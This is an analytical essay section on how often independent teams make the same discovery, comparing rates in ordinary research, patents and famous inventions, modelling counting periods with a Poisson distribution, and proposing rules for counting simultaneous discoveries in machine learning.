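Two teams independently reach the same result perhaps 2–3% of the time in samples of ordinary research, but around 40% of the time or more in lists of famous inventions. The rates differ mainly because important problems attract more people. They also depend on which date one compares, how far apart the discoveries can be, and whether the later discoverers knew about the earlier ones. Someone arguing about the compute-driven view can therefore use accurate facts to make simultaneous discovery look either common or rare.

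### Rates in ordinary research

Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 multiple discoveries can't show what share of discoveries are multiple, because they didn't count the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several studies that do allow an estimate.

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American scientists and mathematicians. According to his *Competition in Science* (1974), more than 60% of them had lost a discovery to another scientist at least once, but only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project, which makes the risk about 2.5% per project. That is consistent with the 60% figure, since a scientist who carries out 40 projects at that risk has a 64% chance of losing at least one discovery.

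Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has much better data. Its journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The database keeps the structure secret until publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same protein before either structure is public, neither can have copied the other's result from the database. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. Just under 5% of the 67,297 projects in their data were in a race, and a project had about a 3% chance of losing one. Using a 2020 draft of the study, Clancy reports that 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers.

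Researchers greatly overestimate how common such races are. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely a competitor was to publish first while a finished paper awaited publication. The 822 who replied put the chance at 27%, nine times the real figure.

Painter and colleagues, whose work Clancy also reviews, looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and later caught on. Of the 3,488 they found, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery was nearer 2–3%, because the same author may have written more than one of the papers introducing a word.

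Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, built a list of simultaneous discoveries by looking for pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite side by side. He found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million biomedical papers indexed in PubMed, or about one pair for every 2,700 papers. This isn't a rate of multiple discovery, because his method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and he can read the full text of at least three papers that cite both.

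Patents give the lowest rate of simultaneous discovery. Until 2013, an American patent went to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied earlier. When two groups applied for the same invention, the patent office held an inquiry, called an interference, to decide who had invented it first. The office decided 1,329 interferences between 1998 and 2014. Clancy divides this by about 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02%.

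But interferences miss people who reinvent something years later. Clancy estimates that at most about 8% of patented inventions are reinvented over the following decade. About 14% of patents led the patent office to object that a later application wasn't new, and at most 57% of such objections were serious enough to block the application. The 8% could be too high, because some of the later applicants may have been copying.

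There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for machine learning. The nearest work, *All roads lead to Rome* (2024), compares the citations of only one pair of independent discoveries, which isn't enough to give a rate. One discovery is a method for finding distinct populations in genetic data, and the other is latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds topics in collections of text.

Simultaneous discoveries would also be harder to count in machine learning than in structural biology. A protein has one right structure, and the database measures how similar two proteins are. Two machine learning papers may present the same method with different mathematics, as the two papers on variational autoencoders did, and somebody has to decide whether the differences matter.

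### Famous inventions attract more inventors

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) argued that two or more teams arrive at almost all significant inventions independently and at nearly the same time. His conclusion matters for patent law, which is supposed to reward inventions that other people wouldn't have made. He called Ogburn and Thomas's work the classic study of the question. But their list includes only multiple discoveries, so it can't show that nearly all discoveries are multiple.

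He also cited evidence that 90–98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. This evidence covers only litigated patents, which are unusual because, as Clancy notes, they are more likely than other patents to have blocked a later application for the same thing.

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* included inventions with only one inventor. Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had worked on each one.

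| What counts as a multiple invention | Inventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more successes or near-successes | 72 | 38% |
| Two or more successes, serious attempts or workable descriptions | 105 | 55% |

He counted a description only if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a transistor-like device therefore counts, although Lilienfeld probably never built one and almost certainly couldn't have with the materials of the time.

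Of the same 190 inventions, 38% are multiple inventions when only working devices count, and 55% are when attempts and descriptions count too. A workable description is roughly a first statement, and a success is at least a working version, so the two rows directly measure how the choice of date changes the count.

The much larger gap between 38% and 3% comes mostly from choosing important inventions. Hill and Stein found the same pattern among proteins. Papers on proteins in a race received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. This could be partly because a race draws attention to a protein. But Hill and Stein also predicted each protein's citations using only facts available before anyone began work on it, and proteins with higher predictions attracted more teams. According to Clancy, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times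 as many submissions as the median group. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the greatest scientific potential give the most people an incentive to enter.

Lists of famous inventions are therefore fair evidence about famous inventions, but little evidence about typical ideas. The examples people use in arguments about AI, such as backpropagation and the Transformer, are among the field's most famous ideas.

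### How a longer period produces more coincidences

Suppose that teams find an idea independently, at random moments, and at a steady average rate. Let m be the expected number of finders in the period one is counting. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random events of this kind, gives the probability of exactly k finders as

P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

The probability that nobody finds the idea is e⁻ᵐ, and the probability of exactly one finder is m e⁻ᵐ. Ideas that nobody finds don't enter the record. So the share of found ideas that have two or more finders is

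1 − m e⁻ᵐ / (1 − e⁻ᵐ)

If an idea attracts one finder every 20 years on average, m is 0.05 for a one-year period. The probability of exactly one finder is then 0.0476, and the probability of at least one is 0.0488. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.975, so about 2.5% of the found ideas have more than one finder, which is close to the measured rates for scientific papers. The next table keeps the same rate of discovery and varies the period.

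| Counting period | Expected finders (m) | Found ideas with two or more finders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| 2 years | 0.1 | 4.9% |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 12% |
| 16 years | 0.8 | 35% |
| 40 years | 2 | 69% |

The 1970 thesis that described backpropagation came 16 years before the 1986 paper that made it famous. Discoveries are no more frequent in the 16-year row than in the first row, but multiple discovery looks 14 times as common.

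The result also depends on when the period starts. The table uses a fixed period, so the first discovery may come near the end, leaving little time for another. If the period starts at the first discovery instead, the chance of another finder within it is 1 − e⁻ᵐ, which is 4.9% for one year and 55% for sixteen.

Potter's cases show how long these periods can be. Lilienfeld's patent came 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own transistor patent. Potter also mentions more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831. These cases are good evidence that many people saw the same possibility, but the inventions weren't simultaneous in any ordinary sense.

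Extra interest also makes simultaneous discovery more common. If ten times as many teams are looking for each idea, m is 0.5 for a single year and, by the formula, 23% of the found ideas have two or more finders.

All these figures assume that later finders don't know about the first. *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos* (2011) applies the same model to mathematical proofs and explicitly assumes that the number of people who solve a problem in a given interval doesn't depend on how many have solved it already. This assumption is often false. If the first finder publishes after a year and everyone else then stops looking, a second finder has only that year, so the chance of a multiple discovery stays near 5%, however long the counting period is. Backpropagation fits the assumption better, because hardly anyone read the 1970 thesis.

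The model also assumes that the problem doesn't get easier with time. According to the strongest version of the compute-driven view, it does, because cheaper computing makes ideas easier to find. If so, discoveries should cluster soon after the hardware becomes good enough, and the Poisson figures provide a baseline for testing this. Chance alone would produce about as many discoveries as the few seen over sixteen years. Several discoveries within a few months of a change in hardware would be much better evidence for the view, provided that no new theory or dataset had arrived at the same time.

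### Improvements that pass for independent discoveries

Counts of simultaneous discoveries also rise when they include people who improved or scaled up something they had read about. Some of Lemley's own examples have this problem. By his account, Edison found a bamboo fibre that worked better as a filament in a light bulb that Sawyer and Man had developed, and they had built on other people's work. Similarly, Glenn Curtiss and others soon built better aircraft than the Wright brothers. These cases show that an invention can have many contributors, but not that the contributors reached the same result independently.

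John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed Lemley's facts about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011). Lemley used the phrase "sequential improvement" in his reply, *Lemley Responds* (2011), and Howells and Katznelson, in *Rebuttal Finale*, took this as a sign that he had given up many of his claims about simultaneous invention. That may be unfair, since Lemley had said from the start that invention was both incremental and simultaneous. But they are right that a series of related improvements is different from several people making the same invention.

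Potter left out derivative work where he could identify it. Thomas Hancock, for example, apparently began developing his way of vulcanising rubber only after he had obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Peter Durand apparently just took Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food and patented it in another country. But Potter generally trusted historians who described efforts as independent, so some derivative work may remain in his 38%.

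Mixing the dates is an especially easy mistake to make in machine learning, where much of the work is getting a published idea to perform better. The diffusion papers of 2015, 2019 and 2020 should not be counted as three independent discoveries, because each later team knew the earlier work.

In Hill and Stein's data, using an earlier date raises the count of simultaneous discoveries and weakens the evidence that they were independent. Their main analysis includes only teams that had deposited a finished structure before a rival's became public. They then added teams that had collected their experimental data by that time but hadn't finished. Among the projects with the necessary dates, this added 1,778 losing teams to the original 979, almost tripling the total.

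The extra teams started independently but finished when the rival's structure was already available to them. On average, they released their own structure more than two years after the rival's, compared with about four months for teams that had already deposited theirs when the rival's came out. They were also more likely to use the published structure to work out their own. They should therefore be counted as having had the same idea for a project, but not as having independently solved the same protein.

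### Coincidences that never enter the record

Other habits, such as crediting only the person who made an idea popular, make multiple discovery look rarer than it is. People noticed Lilienfeld's patent when Bell Labs tried to patent the transistor in 1948. Without that application, they might well have credited the transistor to a single team. Anyone who dates backpropagation to the 1986 paper misses at least four earlier discoverers.

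How a field gives credit affects how many discoverers stay visible. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard notes that scientists can share credit for a discovery, while the patent system gives the whole reward to one team. His own method has a related weakness because it relies on finding papers that share credit. Hill and Stein note that it misses cases in which one team received nearly all the citations or the other team gave up.

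Publication also stops people from completing work that would have counted as a second discovery. Hill and Stein found that losing a race made a team about 20% more likely to leave its project unpublished, even though it had already solved the structure. The database has no record of teams that gave up before depositing anything.

A change in American patent rules gives similar evidence. In 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted a patent, which could take years. Clancy reports a study by Lück and colleagues, who found that earlier publication reduced the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5–15%. Some inventors had evidently been duplicating work only because they couldn't see the pending applications.

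Machine learning researchers usually post their papers online as soon as they finish them, so a rival may have only weeks to make the same discovery independently. If someone makes a given discovery once every 20 years on average, the chance that a second person makes it within a month of the first is 0.4%. If nobody notices the first paper for 16 years, the chance of a second discovery in that time is 55%.

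How fast an idea spreads therefore affects how many people seem to have discovered it. Backpropagation has many discoverers partly because its early versions were obscure. The Transformer has one team of discoverers, but language researchers adopted it almost at once, so nobody had a reason to invent it again. This contrast doesn't show that backpropagation was inevitable and the Transformer wasn't.

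Slow adoption can also lead people to underrate the compute-driven view. The long wait before most large open models used mixtures of experts is evidence against the claim that computing power determines when people adopt methods, but it is irrelevant to the claim that computing power determines when people can show that methods work.

### Why singletons are hard to identify

Showing that nobody else would have made a discovery is harder than showing that somebody else did. In *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?*, johnswentworth (2024) asked LessWrong readers for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He argued that researchers who want their own work to make a difference should study these discoveries, but nobody seemed to have listed them, although there were long lists of multiple discoveries.

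The answers included Shannon's information theory, Einstein's general relativity and Barbara McClintock's discovery that genes can move around the genome. Most are plausible but hard to verify, because researchers who might have made the same discovery are less likely to pursue it once the result is famous.

One respondent suggested that a singleton can be verified only if people neglected it for a long time, as they did Gregor Mendel's work on heredity. Mendel published in 1866, but few biologists paid attention, so his paper didn't stop others from looking for the same laws. Several botanists reached them in 1900, which makes his discovery a multiple, though with a gap of 34 years. If biologists had read him promptly, nobody would have rediscovered the laws, and his discovery would probably be classed as a singleton.

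Vulcanised rubber was another suggestion, because Goodyear worked on it when nobody else was looking for it. A careless count would include it as a multiple invention because Hancock also made it. But Hancock started from Goodyear's rubber, so we can't infer from his work whether anyone would have invented it without Goodyear.

Wars and political divisions come closer to an experiment, because they can keep researchers from learning of each other's work. Clancy describes research by Iaria and colleagues on the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international conferences largely stopped. Scientists' citations of work from the other side fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike each year until the war ended. If both sides had been bound to make the same discoveries, their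 research should have stayed similar.

The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But the separation was incomplete, and the most important results may have spread between the two sides anyway. Clancy notes that it's far from clear that the arrival of Soviet work greatly changed the quality of mathematics.

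Clancy also uses the measured rates to estimate how long it would take someone else to make a lost discovery. If the chance that someone else will publish an idea stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, which might be more realistic for an important idea, it is 12%. Clancy concludes that the main lines of science and technology are fairly secure against such losses, but the smaller ones are not.

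In this account, the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter doubts this is much of a danger. His list includes inventions that people recognised as important only later, such as electrical induction, and multiple invention was still common. He admits this is weak evidence, since he didn't compare such inventions with the rest. His list also can't include an important invention that everyone missed.

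Lemley suggests that the few real singletons often come from accidents or mistakes in experiments. This makes sense, because people solving the same problem with the same tools tend to reach similar answers, while an accident may not happen to anyone else. If so, singletons should be rarer where many people run similar experiments, as they do in most of machine learning today.

### Rules for a fair count

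A count that could help to test the compute-driven view would need to follow a few rules:

1. *Use one idea and one date.* If the question is when people first described an idea, a count should include only descriptions. The idea also needs a fixed definition, because "using attention in a network" has many more discoverers than the exact design of the Transformer. Bikard gives four measures of similarity for each of his pairs, so that other researchers can choose how strict to be.
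2. *State the period in advance.* One year and sixteen years are both defensible, but they give very different results. A count should also keep ties. Hill and Stein dropped races in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart, because they needed a clear winner, but those are the most simultaneous cases of all.
3. *Look for evidence of independence.* Dated drafts, code and experiment logs from before the rival's publication are the best evidence. Citations are less reliable. A third of the losing papers in Hill and Stein's races cited the winner, although the losing teams had finished their structures before the winner's became public. It also helps to know whether both teams consulted the same AI model.
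4. *Don't choose the examples for their fame.* A random sample of papers from one year would be best. Peter Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations behind two leading language models would be a reasonable start, since he didn't choose them for having several discoverers. But it contains only ideas that succeeded, so it would probably give too high a rate.

The number of simultaneous discoveries among the ten ideas compared in the previous section depends on the counting rule. If two teams count whichever stage each reached and however many years separated them, eight of the ten are multiple discoveries, all except the Transformer and the sparse mixture of experts. If only independent first statements within a year of each other count, only the variational autoencoder and speculative decoding clearly qualify.

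Backpropagation would also count as a simultaneous discovery if the period were two years, because Ostrovskii's paper appeared in 1971, the year after Linnainmaa's thesis. The famous cluster of papers from 1985 and 1986 wouldn't count, because the idea had first been stated about 15 years earlier. Whether reasoning models count is a matter of judgment, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published separately but both knew that OpenAI had succeeded.

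The number of multiple discoveries among these ten ideas can therefore range from two to eight. None of these counts shows how common multiple discovery is in machine learning as a whole, because all ten ideas are well known.
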